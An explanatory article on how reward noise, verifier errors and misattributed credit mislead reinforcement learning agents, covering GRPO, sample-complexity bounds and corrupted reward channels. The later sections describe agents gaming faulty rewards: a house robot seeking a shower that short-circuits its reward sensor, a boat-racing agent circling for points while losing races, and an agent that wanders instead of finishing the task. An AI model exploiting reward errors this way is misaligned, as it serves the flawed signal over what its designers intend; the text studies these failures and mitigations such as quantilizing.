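# Reward noise and misattributed outcomes in reinforcement learning

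## How an agent learns from reward, and three ways an outcome can mislead it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error, without being shown the right ones. The program makes a decision, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself so that decisions with high scores become more likely. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to play board games and video games, run climate-control systems, and steer stratospheric balloons. Developers of language models use it to improve their models' answers.

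A score is only evidence about the decisions that came before it, because sensible decisions sometimes end badly and foolish ones go unpunished. The score can mislead an agent in three ways. The agent may credit the wrong decision for the result, the score may be wrong, or the score may be right but the result due to chance.

### The basic terms

The program that learns is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its *environment*. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes a cycle in which the agent observes the environment's current condition (the *state*), chooses an *action*, and may then receive a feedback signal, the *reward*. The action changes the state and the cycle repeats, often until an *episode* ends, as a game of chess ends. The *return* is the sum of the rewards that follow an action or of those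 received over an episode. Many formulas shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward three steps away is multiplied by γ³.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in each state, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The *optimal policy* has the highest expected return, which is the average return over all possible random outcomes. The agent never observes this average directly because it receives only one return at a time.

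The *value* of a state, V(s), is the average return the policy earns starting from that state. Q(s,a) is the average return if the agent takes action a in that state and then follows its policy. The *advantage* of the action, Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much more return it earns on average than the policy's usual behaviour in that state.

A small example illustrates most of this. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. The better action succeeds with probability 0.7 and the worse with probability 0.5. Success gives a reward of 1, failure gives 0, and the episode then ends, so the return is just that one reward. The optimal policy always takes the better action. An agent that picks each action half the time gets an average reward of 0.6, so for that agent the better action has an advantage of +0.1 and the worse action an advantage of −0.1. The agent doesn't know these probabilities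 and sees only the ones and zeros it receives as rewards.

### Learning values, and learning a policy directly

One family of methods estimates values and then takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from an occasional experiment. The standard tool for learning the estimates is the temporal-difference update. The agent is in state s, acts, receives reward r and arrives in a new state s′. It then revises its estimate for the state that it left:

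V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The bracket holds the temporal-difference error, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as the gap between the prediction and what occurred. The step size α, say 0.1, sets the fraction of this error that is added to the estimate. The half-and-half agent in the example may already have the correct estimate of 0.6. A failure then lowers it to 0.6 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.6) = 0.54, and a success raises it to 0.64, so either outcome makes the estimate slightly wrong. Failures are rarer than successes but move the estimate further, so the changes from 0.6 average to zero.

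Because the update corrects one estimate using another, the agent can learn before the episode ends. However, information about a reward spreads slowly to earlier states. If all the estimates start at zero and the only reward arrives at the end of a ten-step episode, the first success changes only the estimate for the last state. The estimate for the second-to-last state does not change until a later visit.

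The other family adjusts the policy itself. The policy has parameters θ (in a language model, the weights of the network), and the simplest method of this kind, REINFORCE, changes them after an action by

θ ← θ + α (G − b) ∇ log π(a|s)

Here G is the return that followed the action, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in parameter space that most increases the probability of taking that action. The reference value b is called the *baseline*. The update makes the action more likely when G exceeds b and less likely when G is below b. If b is the value of the state, then G − b is a single-sample estimate of the advantage.

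Subtracting a baseline from the reward can make updates vary less around their average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the average itself doesn't change if the baseline depends only on the state. The action probabilities always add up to one, so subtracting the same amount for every action cancels out on average. If the half-and-half agent has a single parameter that shifts probability between its two actions through a logistic curve, the average update, ignoring step size, is 0.05 toward the better action with or without a baseline. A baseline of 0.6 reduces the variance of a single update from 0.1475 to 0.0575, a cut of about 60%.

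That is a large improvement, but the signal is still poor. The standard deviation of one update remains nearly five times the size of the average update, and two updates in five push the agent toward the worse action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, identifies the same central difficulty with policy gradients, which is that the gradient is hard to estimate with low variance even though it is easy to write down.

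### Group scores for language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In training, each token is an action and the text so far is the state. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a *verifier*, such as a program that compares the final answer with a known solution, determines whether the finished answer earns a reward. One complete attempt at a task is a *rollout*.

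To use V(s) as the baseline, the developers would have to train a second network that predicts the reward from every half-written answer. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, objected that this network is typically about as large as the model itself, and that it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token carries a score. The paper's alternative was group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model answers the same question several times (64 times in the paper's own training runs), and the rollouts serve as a yardstick for each other:

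advantage of a rollout = (its reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token of the rollout receives this number as its advantage. Suppose two rollouts in a group of eight are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each token of a correct rollout gets +1.73 and each token of a wrong one gets −0.58.

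The group mean takes little compute, but it is an imperfect estimate of the question's value. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the quality of the estimate depends on the size of the group and on how much its rewards differ. When all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero, as *VERPO* (2026) notes of its own variant, which subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. The model then learns nothing from that group. Dividing by the standard deviation also introduces some bias. *PearlVLA* (2026), which applies group scores to robot control, explains that the mean and the standard deviation come from the same small sample as the rewards they normalize, so the resulting scores rank attempts against each other but do not give an unbiased estimate of the gradient of expected reward.

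### Credit for the wrong action

The two-action agent makes a single decision, so it is clear which decision to credit for the outcome. A chess program makes a vast number of internal decisions before the game ends in a win or a loss, and it must somehow divide the credit among them. *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky, 1961) calls this the credit assignment problem. Minsky considered giving each decision in a million-decision task a millionth of the credit. He concluded that this works in special cases, where the decisions are sufficiently independent, and that systems built this way are correspondingly weak at solving problems. GRPO's rule is similar to these equal shares, because it assigns the same number to every token in a response.

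Pignatelli and colleagues define the problem more exactly as learning how much an action influences an outcome from a finite amount of experience. They illustrate it with a small maze in which the first move alone decides whether the agent will reach the reward. After a good first move, the agent gets the reward whatever it does, so every later move is optimal even though none affects the outcome. An agent can therefore act optimally without having learned which of its actions mattered.

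They also describe a trade-off in how to measure an action's influence. A causal measure would still hold when the environment or the goal changes, but causes are hard to infer from a record of what followed what. Values such as Q(s,a) are easier to learn because they capture a statistical association between actions and returns. These values are enough for choosing actions in a fixed task but unreliable when the task changes.

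*Misattribution* means crediting an outcome to an action that did not cause it. Someone with a cold drinks herbal tea on the fifth day, feels better on the sixth, and credits the tea. The patient is right about feeling better but wrong about the cause. Arumugam and Griffiths, in *On Temporal Credit Assignment and Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, see the same fallacy, *post hoc, ergo propter hoc*, in classic reinforcement learning algorithms, which credit the most recent states and actions when something unexpected happens.

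A test problem about an umbrella illustrates the difficulty of assigning credit. At the first step, the agent sees a weather forecast and may pick up an umbrella. It then makes a long series of decisions that have no effect. If it rains at the end, the agent earns a positive reward with the umbrella and a negative one without it. Assigning credit by recency credits the irrelevant decisions just before the rain, and the longer the series, the harder it is to identify the decision that mattered. Arumugam and Griffiths write that the problem matters more than ever now that language models choose hundreds or thousands of tokens before receiving a single binary reward. A rollout that contains a mistake and a later correction can still end in the right answer, and GRPO then reinforces the mistake as strongly as the correction.

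### Errors in the reward

So far we have assumed that the reward is accurate, but it can be wrong. The *true reward* is what the designer intends, and the *observed reward* is what the agent receives. When rewards are 0 or 1, the two can differ in only two ways. A *false positive* is a reward for a bad result, and a *false negative* is a missing reward for a good one. We write ρ+ for the share of bad results that are rewarded and ρ− for the share of good results that are not.

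Marking school exams can produce both random and systematic error. A teacher who marks a large pile of papers late at night will pass some wrong answers and fail some right ones. These mistakes are *random error* if, for a given true reward, the chance of a mistake does not depend on the situation or on what the agent did, which here means who wrote the paper and what it contains. The error still counts as random if the teacher passes wrong answers at a different rate than they fail right ones. A teacher who gives long answers the benefit of the doubt makes a *systematic error*, because the chance of a mistake now depends on the answer's length, and a pupil can learn to write longer answers.

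An error is systematic if it depends on some feature of the answer, even if it occurs irregularly. The teacher who favors long answers makes a systematic error even if he does so only now and then. The overall error rate doesn't show whether errors are systematic. A marker who wrongly passes 10% of bad answers may pass long and short ones at the same rate or, if half of the bad answers are long, may pass 20% of the long ones and none of the short ones.

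In group scoring, one mistaken reward also changes the advantages of the other rollouts in the group. In the earlier example, two of eight rollouts were correct. If the verifier also passes one of the six wrong ones, that rollout's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29. The two correct rollouts fall from +1.73 to +1.29, and the five remaining wrong ones fall to −0.77, although their own rewards have not changed. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) analyses the general case, in which rewards can take any size. Dividing by the group's spread hides the size of the faulty reward but distributes its effect across the whole group, and a large enough error nearly erases the differences between the accurately scored rollouts.

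### Luck

A goalkeeper knows that a striker shoots to the left seven times in ten. She dives left, and the ball goes right. The goal is recorded correctly, and it is clear which dive preceded it, but diving left was still the correct choice. *Luck* in this sense is the part of a true outcome that comes from chance in the environment and not from the agent's action. Pignatelli and colleagues list the difficulty of telling lucky outcomes from the results of informed decisions among the main reasons credit assignment is hard.

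The agent cannot tell what caused a bad score. Suppose it tries the better of the two actions 100 times, and the verifier misses a tenth of the successes but makes no other mistakes. On average, 30 tries fail through bad luck, and 7 of the 70 successes go unrewarded. The agent receives 37 zeros and cannot distinguish the 7 missed successes from the 30 real failures.

Even if the verifier's rewards are accurate, luck can mislead an agent that tries each action only once.

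| Better action | Worse action | Probability | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| succeeds | fails | 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% | the better |
| fails | succeeds | 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% | the worse |
| succeeds | succeeds | 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% | neither |
| fails | fails | 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% | neither |

After one try of each action, the worse action looks better 15% of the time, the better action looks better 35% of the time, and the two tie 50% of the time. An agent that picks the higher score, and tosses a coin after a tie, ends up with the worse action 40% of the time, compared with 50% if it had tossed a coin without trying either. Unless the agent can observe the chance event and allow for it, it can only try both actions again, and the number of tries it needs grows quickly as the two success rates get closer.

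## What theory proves about noise that averages out

Trying both actions repeatedly helps because chance errors tend to cancel in an average. Under some conditions, this is enough to find the optimal policy, and mathematicians have worked out roughly how many tries it takes.

### Why zero-mean noise leaves the best policy unchanged

Suppose the observed reward is the true reward plus noise that averages zero for every action in every state. A return is a sum of rewards, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the noise doesn't change any policy's expected return. The policy that was best without the noise is therefore still best with it.

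The same fact is visible in the Bellman optimality equation, which defines the value of an action when the agent acts optimally from then on:

Q\*(s,a) = r̄(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) max Q\*(s′,b)

Here r̄(s,a) is the mean reward for action a in state s, and p(s′|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum is over all possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions b available there. Rewards enter the equation only through their means, so a task that always gives a reward of 0.5 for some action has the same solution as one that gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. The solution also stays the same if the noise is much larger for one action than for another, as long as its mean is zero for both.

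### Random errors in a binary reward

Errors in a 0-or-1 reward do not average zero, because an error can only raise the score of a bad result and only lower the score of a good one. Their effect on the averages is still simple. Take an action that truly succeeds with probability p. A success earns an observed reward with probability 1 − ρ−, and a failure earns one with probability ρ+, so

expected observed reward = p(1 − ρ−) + (1 − p)ρ+ = ρ+ + J × p

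where J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ− and p is also the expected true reward. The errors multiply every action's average by J and then add ρ+. If J is positive, neither step changes the order of the actions in a one-step choice.

With ρ+ = ρ− = 0.2, J is 0.6. Actions with success rates of 0.7 and 0.5 then have average observed rewards of 0.62 and 0.50, so the better action still has the higher average. The two error rates can differ, and one can be large. A verifier that misses 70% of good results and passes 10% of bad ones has a J of 0.2, which also preserves the order. When J is zero, every action averages ρ+, so the rewards don't show which is better. When J is negative, the order reverses. For example, at ρ+ = ρ− = 0.6, the better action averages 0.46 and the worse one 0.50.

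This guarantee holds only for rewards with two levels. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, describe the general case with a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that each true reward turns into each observed one. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) points out that similar errors can change the optimal policy. Suppose the possible rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and a faulty sensor reports a true 2 as 0 in 60% of cases but makes no other mistakes. An action that always earns 2 then has an average observed reward of 0.8, so it appears worse than an action that always earns 1.

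### The price in tries

Even when noise doesn't change which of two actions has the higher average reward, it can take many samples to find out which one does. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an average of independent, bounded results lands far from its expected value, gives a simple estimate of how many.

Suppose the agent tries both actions n times and pairs up the results. In each pair, the better action's reward minus the worse action's reward lies between −1 and 1, and it averages Δ, the gap between the two success rates. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the better action fails to come out ahead is at most e^(−nΔ²/2). Setting this equal to an acceptable error probability δ gives

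n = (2/Δ²) ln(1/δ) tries per action

For the two-action example, Δ is 0.2. At δ = 0.05 the formula gives about 150 tries of each action. With ρ+ = ρ− = 0.2 the gap shrinks to 0.12 and the number rises to about 416. In general, random errors multiply the gap by J and the number of tries by 1/J². The verifier with a J of 0.2 preserves the order of the actions, but the agent would need about 3,700 tries of each for the same confidence. Wang and colleagues found the same factor in a longer task. They studied a form of Q-learning that corrects its rewards using known error rates, and their upper bound on the samples it needs grows by a factor of 1/J² in the binary case.

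These counts are higher than necessary. Treating the results as 2n separate numbers, rather than n pairs, halves them to 75 and 208. Hoeffding's inequality also covers every distribution on values between 0 and 1, including those with more variance than these. A normal approximation for these success rates gives about 31 tries each with accurate rewards and 91 with the errors.

### Why no agent can do much better

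All these counts apply when someone knows the gap and chooses n in advance. An agent usually doesn't know the gap and must decide when to stop sampling. Statisticians call this problem best-arm identification, after the arms of slot machines.

Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, proved a limit that applies to any method of choosing actions and deciding when to stop. The method only has to be reliable, in the sense that it names the best action with probability at least 1 − δ whatever the true success rates are. For two actions, its expected total number of tries τ satisfies

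E[τ] ≥ (1/c\*) ln(1/(2.4δ))

The quantity c\* measures how much evidence a try can provide. It depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P,Q), the average strength of the evidence against distribution Q in a single result when P is the truth. Each alternative world in which the worse action would be the better one has a value, which is the larger of the two actions' divergences from the truth, and c\* is the smallest of these values.

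This is because the agent must give different answers in the two worlds, and it cannot be right 95% of the time in each if its records would look almost the same in both. For success rates of 0.7 and 0.5, both actions have success rates close to 0.601 in the hardest alternative, with the originally worse action barely ahead. That gives a c\* of 0.021, so at δ = 0.05 the agent needs at least 101 tries on average, counting both actions.

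| | Accurate rewards | ρ+ = ρ− = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average observed rewards | 0.70 and 0.50 | 0.62 and 0.50 |
| Tries per action, Hoeffding with pairs | 150 | 416 |
| Tries per action, Hoeffding without pairs | 75 | 208 |
| Tries per action, normal approximation | 31 | 91 |
| Minimum average total for both actions, success rates unknown | 101 | 289 |

A total of 101 tries is about 50 per action, more than the 31 from the normal approximation. The two figures don't contradict each other, because a plan to stop after 31 tries does not meet the reliability requirement. It works for a gap of 0.2 but would fail too often if the gap were 0.02.

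For close success rates near μ, 1/c\* is approximately 8μ(1 − μ)/Δ². An agent therefore needs about four times as many tries when the gap halves, because of the difficulty of the problem and not a weakness of Hoeffding's method. Kaufmann and colleagues also analysed a simple rule that alternates between the actions and stops once their averages are far enough apart. For small δ, the expected total number of tries under this rule is about (2/Δ²) ln(1/δ), which is close to the minimum when the success rates are near one half. The rule wastes more tries when both rates are close to 0 or 1, because results then vary less than the rule allows for. With more than two actions, each action adds to the number of tries needed, and those nearly tied with the best action add the most.

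### Lower bounds for sequences of decisions

In a longer task the agent has to identify a whole policy. The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process, in which the chances of each reward and next state depend only on the current state and action. Al Marjani and Proutiere (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling for Best Policy Identification in Markov Decision Processes*, extended the argument about alternative worlds to this setting. Any method that names the optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ needs an expected number of samples of at least

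E[τ] ≥ T\* × kl(δ, 1 − δ), with 1/T\* = max over ω of min over ψ of Σ ω(s,a) KL(s,a)

The factor kl(δ, 1 − δ) is the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities δ and 1 − δ. It is 2.65 at δ = 0.05 and approaches ln(1/δ) as δ shrinks. The weight ω(s,a) is the share of samples in which the agent takes action a in state s. The alternative ψ is a process in which the true optimal policy is no longer optimal, and KL(s,a) is the average evidence against ψ from one sample of the reward and next state. T\* is therefore the number of samples needed per unit of evidence when the agent divides its samples in the best possible way against the alternative that is hardest to rule out.

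Solving this optimization exactly is hard, so Al Marjani and Proutiere derived an upper bound on T\* with separate terms for the rewards and transitions that must be learned. Learning the reward of an inferior action contributes 2/Δ², where Δ is now the value lost by taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards. Learning where the action leads adds a term that grows with the variance of the next state's value. Random transitions therefore raise the bound even when every reward is accurate. Two further terms cover the rewards and transitions that follow under the optimal policy. The reward term alone grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

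The result assumes that there is a single optimal policy and that the agent can sample any action in any state on request. A real agent has to travel to a state before it can act there. Kone and Jamieson (2026), in *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, give a newer bound for episodes of fixed length that takes the travel into account:

E[τ] ≥ (1/Γ) ln(1/(2.4δ))

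Here τ is the number of episodes, and Γ is the evidence that the best exploration policy can collect per episode against the hardest alternative. Unlike in T\*, the agent can only use mixtures of states and actions that some policy could produce. The bound assumes normally distributed rewards and, again, a unique optimal policy.

Kone and Jamieson also built an algorithm that meets the bound as δ goes to zero. After each episode, it identifies the policy that looks best so far, then randomly draws plausible versions of the task until it finds one in which a different policy would be best. It explores where that version differs most from its current estimates. The algorithm had its largest advantage over methods that explored by following whichever policy looked most promising in a test task where the agent had to start with inferior actions to reach the states it needed to learn about.

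Guarantees for vanishing δ can poorly predict how many samples an algorithm needs at ordinary confidence levels. In Al Marjani and Proutiere's experiments, their algorithm used more samples than its limiting guarantee at moderate values of δ and matched it only at δ = 10⁻¹⁴. Kone and Jamieson list tight guarantees at moderate confidence as an open problem. How the required number of samples depends on the problem is better settled. According to the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), dependence on inverse squared gaps and the difficulty of reaching states is unavoidable, up to logarithmic factors.

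### Episodes of different lengths

The formula ρ+ + J × p covers one reward. If the verifier scores every step, the added ρ+ accumulates, and for an undiscounted episode

expected observed return = J × true return + ρ+ × number of steps

When all episodes have the same length, each policy gains the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same, but the ranking may change when the agent can influence the length. Suppose the agent can either finish in one step for a reward of 1, or wander for ten steps with no reward and then finish for the same reward of 1. With ρ+ = ρ− = 0.2 at every step, finishing now has an expected observed return of 0.8. Wandering first has an expected observed return of 2.8, because false positives over the ten extra steps add an expected 2 to the 0.8 for finishing.

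Without discounting, the true returns in this example are tied, but with a little discounting, the observed rewards favor the worse option. At γ = 0.99, finishing now has a true return of 1 and an observed return of 0.80, while wandering first has a true return of 0.90 and an observed return of 2.64. Never finishing has an even higher observed return, because a reward of 0.2 per step forever is worth 20. Even though the errors are purely random and J is 0.6, the optimal policy for the observed rewards is to wander and never complete the task. More data would only make the agent converge on this policy more reliably.

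In general, adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged if all paths from any given state have the same length, but can change them otherwise (*Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, 2022). *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) deals with a related problem in learned rewards by adding endless steps with zero reward after the end of an episode. That would not help here, because adding exact zeros leaves the returns at 0.8 and 2.8. The extra steps would help only if the same faulty verifier scored them. Ten such steps after the early finish would add 2 to its return and restore the tie. The problem also disappears if the verifier scores each episode only once, at the end, or if the noise has a mean of zero at every step.

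### Heavy tails and other objectives

Hoeffding's inequality requires bounded rewards, but some noise has heavy tails, meaning extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. A sensor might, once in a thousand readings on average, add or subtract 1,000 with equal probability. This noise has a mean of zero, so it doesn't change the best policy. However, 150 tries of an action have a 14% chance of including at least one such reading, and each one moves the average by 6.7, more than thirty times the gap between the two actions.

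*Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis* (2026) reviews what an agent can do if it knows only that the variance is finite. The plain average is provably suboptimal in this case. Chebyshev's inequality still limits its error, but the number of tries needed for that guarantee grows in proportion to 1/δ instead of ln(1/δ). Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 multiplies the tries by 100, compared with about 2.5 under Hoeffding's inequality.

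An estimator called median-of-means restores the logarithmic dependence on 1/δ. The agent divides its results into k equal blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of the k averages. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of a block of N results misses the true mean by more than 2σ/√N at most a quarter of the time, where σ is the standard deviation. The median can miss by that much only if at least half of the block averages do, and the chance of this is at most e^(−k/8). About 24 blocks are enough for δ = 0.05. In the sensor example, one wild reading affects only one block's average, so it hardly moves the median.

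*Bandits with heavy tail* (2012) applies the method to choosing between actions, and its condition on the noise is weak enough to allow some distributions with infinite variance. However, the agent must choose the number of blocks to suit the required confidence. No estimator of the mean can help if the noise has no mean. With Cauchy noise, for example, the average of a million errors is as widely spread as a single error.

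The invariance result also applies only to agents that maximize the mean. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) studies an objective that accounts for risk. A risk-averse version of it scores an action by −ln E[e^(−G)], where G is the return, and so penalizes low returns heavily. Suppose one action has a true reward of 0.6 and another 0.5, but a fair coin flip adds 1 to or subtracts 1 from the first action's reward. The first action still has the higher mean, but its entropic score falls to 0.17, below the second action's 0.5. If the same independent noise affected both actions, it would lower both scores equally and leave their order unchanged in this one-step choice.

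### Step sizes in Q-learning

Even when the averages identify the best policy, the learning rule has to find them. Q-learning applies the temporal-difference update to action values and assumes that the agent will take the best next action:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a)]

The standard convergence theorem, which *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) states for any finite Markov decision process, places two conditions on the step sizes α. For every action in every state, over all the updates of its estimate,

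Σ α = ∞ and Σ α² < ∞

The Robbins–Monro conditions require the step sizes to have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. The infinite sum lets the estimate move any distance away from a bad starting value. The finite sum of squares limits the total variance that the noise adds, so the fluctuations die out. A step size of 1/n on the nth try meets both conditions, and in a one-step choice it makes the estimate equal to the plain average of the results.

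*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares four choices of step size over 20,000 steps:

| Step size at visit n | Σ α | Σ α² | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | infinite | infinite | 0.171 |
| 1/n² | finite | finite | 4.029 |
| 1/n | infinite | finite | 1.713 |
| 1/n^0.7 | infinite | finite | 0.045 |

With a step size of 1/n², the steps shrink so fast that the estimate stalls far from the answer. With 1/n, the estimate would eventually reach the answer, but after 20,000 steps its error is still ten times the error with a constant step size, even though the constant step size violates the convergence conditions. Convergence in the limit evidently guarantees little about the error after any particular amount of training.

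The weakness of a constant step is that its estimates never settle. In the two-action example with a step of 0.1, the worse action still has the higher estimate about 10% of the time late in training. With ρ+ = ρ− = 0.2, this rises to about 23% and stays there however much data the agent collects. One remedy is to average the successive estimates. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites proofs that averaging achieves optimal rates with slowly shrinking or constant steps, but these proofs cover convex optimization and regression, not Q-learning.

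The convergence proof in *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) also assumes that the errors have a mean of zero, given everything that happened earlier, and a bounded second moment, so it does not cover noise with infinite variance. *Convergence of Q-value in case of Gaussian rewards* (2020) extends convergence to normally distributed rewards, which have no upper or lower limit. With binary errors, Q-learning still converges, but to the optimal values for the observed rewards, and these can favour the wrong policy when episodes vary in length.

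Because Σ α must be infinite for every action in every state, the agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often. The theorem therefore does not apply to an agent that permanently abandons an action after a few unlucky tries. *Robbins-Monro conditions for persistent exploration learning strategies* (2018) shows that the agent may experiment less and less as it learns, provided that it keeps returning to every state and its step sizes suit the rate of decline.

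## Reward errors that can hide the best policy, in theory and in simulated tasks

Unlike a random error, an error that depends on the state can raise the average observed reward of one action without changing the others. More data then only reinforces the wrong choice, and whether the agent can do better depends on what prior information it has about the errors.

### A decision process with a corrupted reward

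*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models this problem as a Markov decision process with finitely many states, actions and rewards, where all rewards are between 0 and 1 and each state s has a corruption function C_s. If the true reward in state s is r, the agent observes C_s(r), which equals r in an honest state. In the paper's example of a corrupt state, a shower short-circuits a house robot's reward sensor, so the robot observes a reward of 1 there whatever the true reward is. A corrupt state gives the same false reading on every visit, so averaging repeated readings does not reduce the error.

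They measure an agent by its *regret*, the expected true reward it loses over t steps compared with the best policy for someone who knew the true rewards. The agent knows only the class of worlds it might be in, and its worst-case regret is its highest regret in any of them.

The no-free-lunch theorem concerns the widest possible class. Suppose that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and that the class contains every true reward function and every corruption function. Then for every policy π, every starting state and every t,

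worst-case regret of π ≥ ½ × worst-case regret of the worst policy

A "policy" here may use the whole history of states and observed rewards, so the theorem covers every learning method.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. The mirror world replaces each true reward r with 1 − r and changes the corruption function so that the observed rewards stay the same. Suppose the robot can stand in the shower or bake cakes:

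| | Observed reward | True reward, first world | True reward, mirror world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baking cakes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In the first world the sensor fails in the shower and works in the kitchen, and in the mirror world the reverse is true. The robot receives the same data in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step. If it spends a share x of 100 steps in the shower, its regret is 80x in the first world and 80(1 − x) in the mirror world. These average 40, so the larger is at least 40, which is half of the 80 that the worst policy loses. A robot that chooses its room by coin toss at every step achieves 40 without learning anything. The general proof applies the same averaging to the world with the largest difference between its best and worst policies.

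The two worlds produce the same records, so no number of tries can distinguish them. The two-action example has the same ambiguity. Average observed rewards of 0.62 and 0.50 fit success rates of 0.7 and 0.5 with ρ+ = ρ− = 0.2, in which case the first action is better. They fit success rates of 0.3 and 0.5 with ρ+ = ρ− = 0.8 equally well, in which case the second action is better. Identifying the better action requires outside knowledge of the sign of J.

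### Limiting the number of corrupt states is not enough

The obvious way around this problem is to rule out some of the corruption functions. Everitt and colleagues did this by assuming that certain states are known to be safe, and that at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. They considered assuming instead that observed rewards are always close to true ones, but rejected this because it fails in every case that motivated them. In one of those cases, an agent in a boat-racing game collected points by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race.

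This doesn't help an ordinary agent much, even in an easy environment where it can reach every state and stay there, and where at least half of the risky states have true rewards of 0.5 or more. Suppose there are 25 risky states, with observed rewards of 1/25, 2/25 and so on up to 1, and the agent settles in the state with an observed reward of 1. In one possible world, that state's true reward is 1/25, the state with an observed reward of 1/25 has a true reward of 1, and the other 23 observed rewards are correct. With only two corrupt states, the agent then gets 0.96 less reward per step than it could, forever.

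A Bayesian agent that treats observed rewards purely as evidence and maximizes the true reward it expects can suffer the same loss. Everitt and colleagues proved this for agents whose prior beliefs lead them to prefer one state after seeing every state. If such an agent distrusts the state with an observed reward of 1 and picks another, that choice fails in some other world with two corrupt states. Because the problem lies in the data, reasoning better from the same data does not remove it.

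### Learning about a state from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so it gets no evidence that a state's observed reward is inflated. With *decoupled* feedback, an agent in one state receives a reading of the reward in another. For example, the robot might ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

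Suppose there are two states, at most one of which is corrupt, and in each state the agent observes that the rewards of the two states are (0, 1). If the true rewards were anything else, both states would have to be corrupt, so the agent can conclude that they are (0, 1). An ordinary agent would observe only the reward of the state it is in, 0 in the first and 1 in the second. It could rule out (1, 0) but not (0, 0) or (1, 1).

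In general, the agent learns the true reward of every state in finite expected time if it can observe each one either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. At most q of the readings can be false, so a majority vote among more than 2q is always right. In the proof, the agent moves at random until it has collected every reading, which gives a time bound of 4D|A|^(2D)|S|³ steps, where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states, and D is the expected travel time between the two states furthest apart. For a five-by-five grid with five actions and D = 8, the bound is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps, so the theorem does not show that the agent learns the rewards quickly.

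It also assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on what it asks about. That assumption suits a broken sensor, but if the people in every room share the mistaken belief that showers are good for robots, a majority vote will confirm the mistake. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that biased evaluations need different assumptions, and that without any limit on corruption an agent cannot distinguish consistent errors from the truth.

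### Choosing at random among good-looking states

If the agent has no second source of information, it can still avoid betting everything on the highest reading. A *quantilizing* agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. Under the easy-environment assumptions, at least a share 1 − δ of all states makes the list, and at most q of them are corrupt. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least

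δ × (1 − q / ((1 − δ)|S|))

The threshold that maximizes this is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which limits the average regret to 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))². With one corrupt state in a thousand the limit is 0.06, and with one in 25 it is 0.36, compared with 0.96 for the agents above.

Randomizing helps because a maximizing agent seeks out the states whose reward readings are too high. It would gain nothing if corrupt states were scattered by chance. The agent must also randomize over states, not just actions. If most actions lead to the corrupt state, an agent that usually takes the best-looking action and sometimes a random one can still end up there nearly all the time.

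Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a 25-tile grid. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, one to four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and every other tile gave 0.1. The table shows average rewards after a million steps, over 100 runs. Its last column is the calculated expected reward from picking at random, with equal odds, from the goal tiles and the corrupt one.

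| Goal tiles | Q-learning, observed | Q-learning, true | Quantilizing, δ = 0.2, true | Quantilizing, δ = 0.8, true | Even draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.923 | 0.009 | 0.378 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.031 | 0.594 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.924 | 0.009 | 0.738 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

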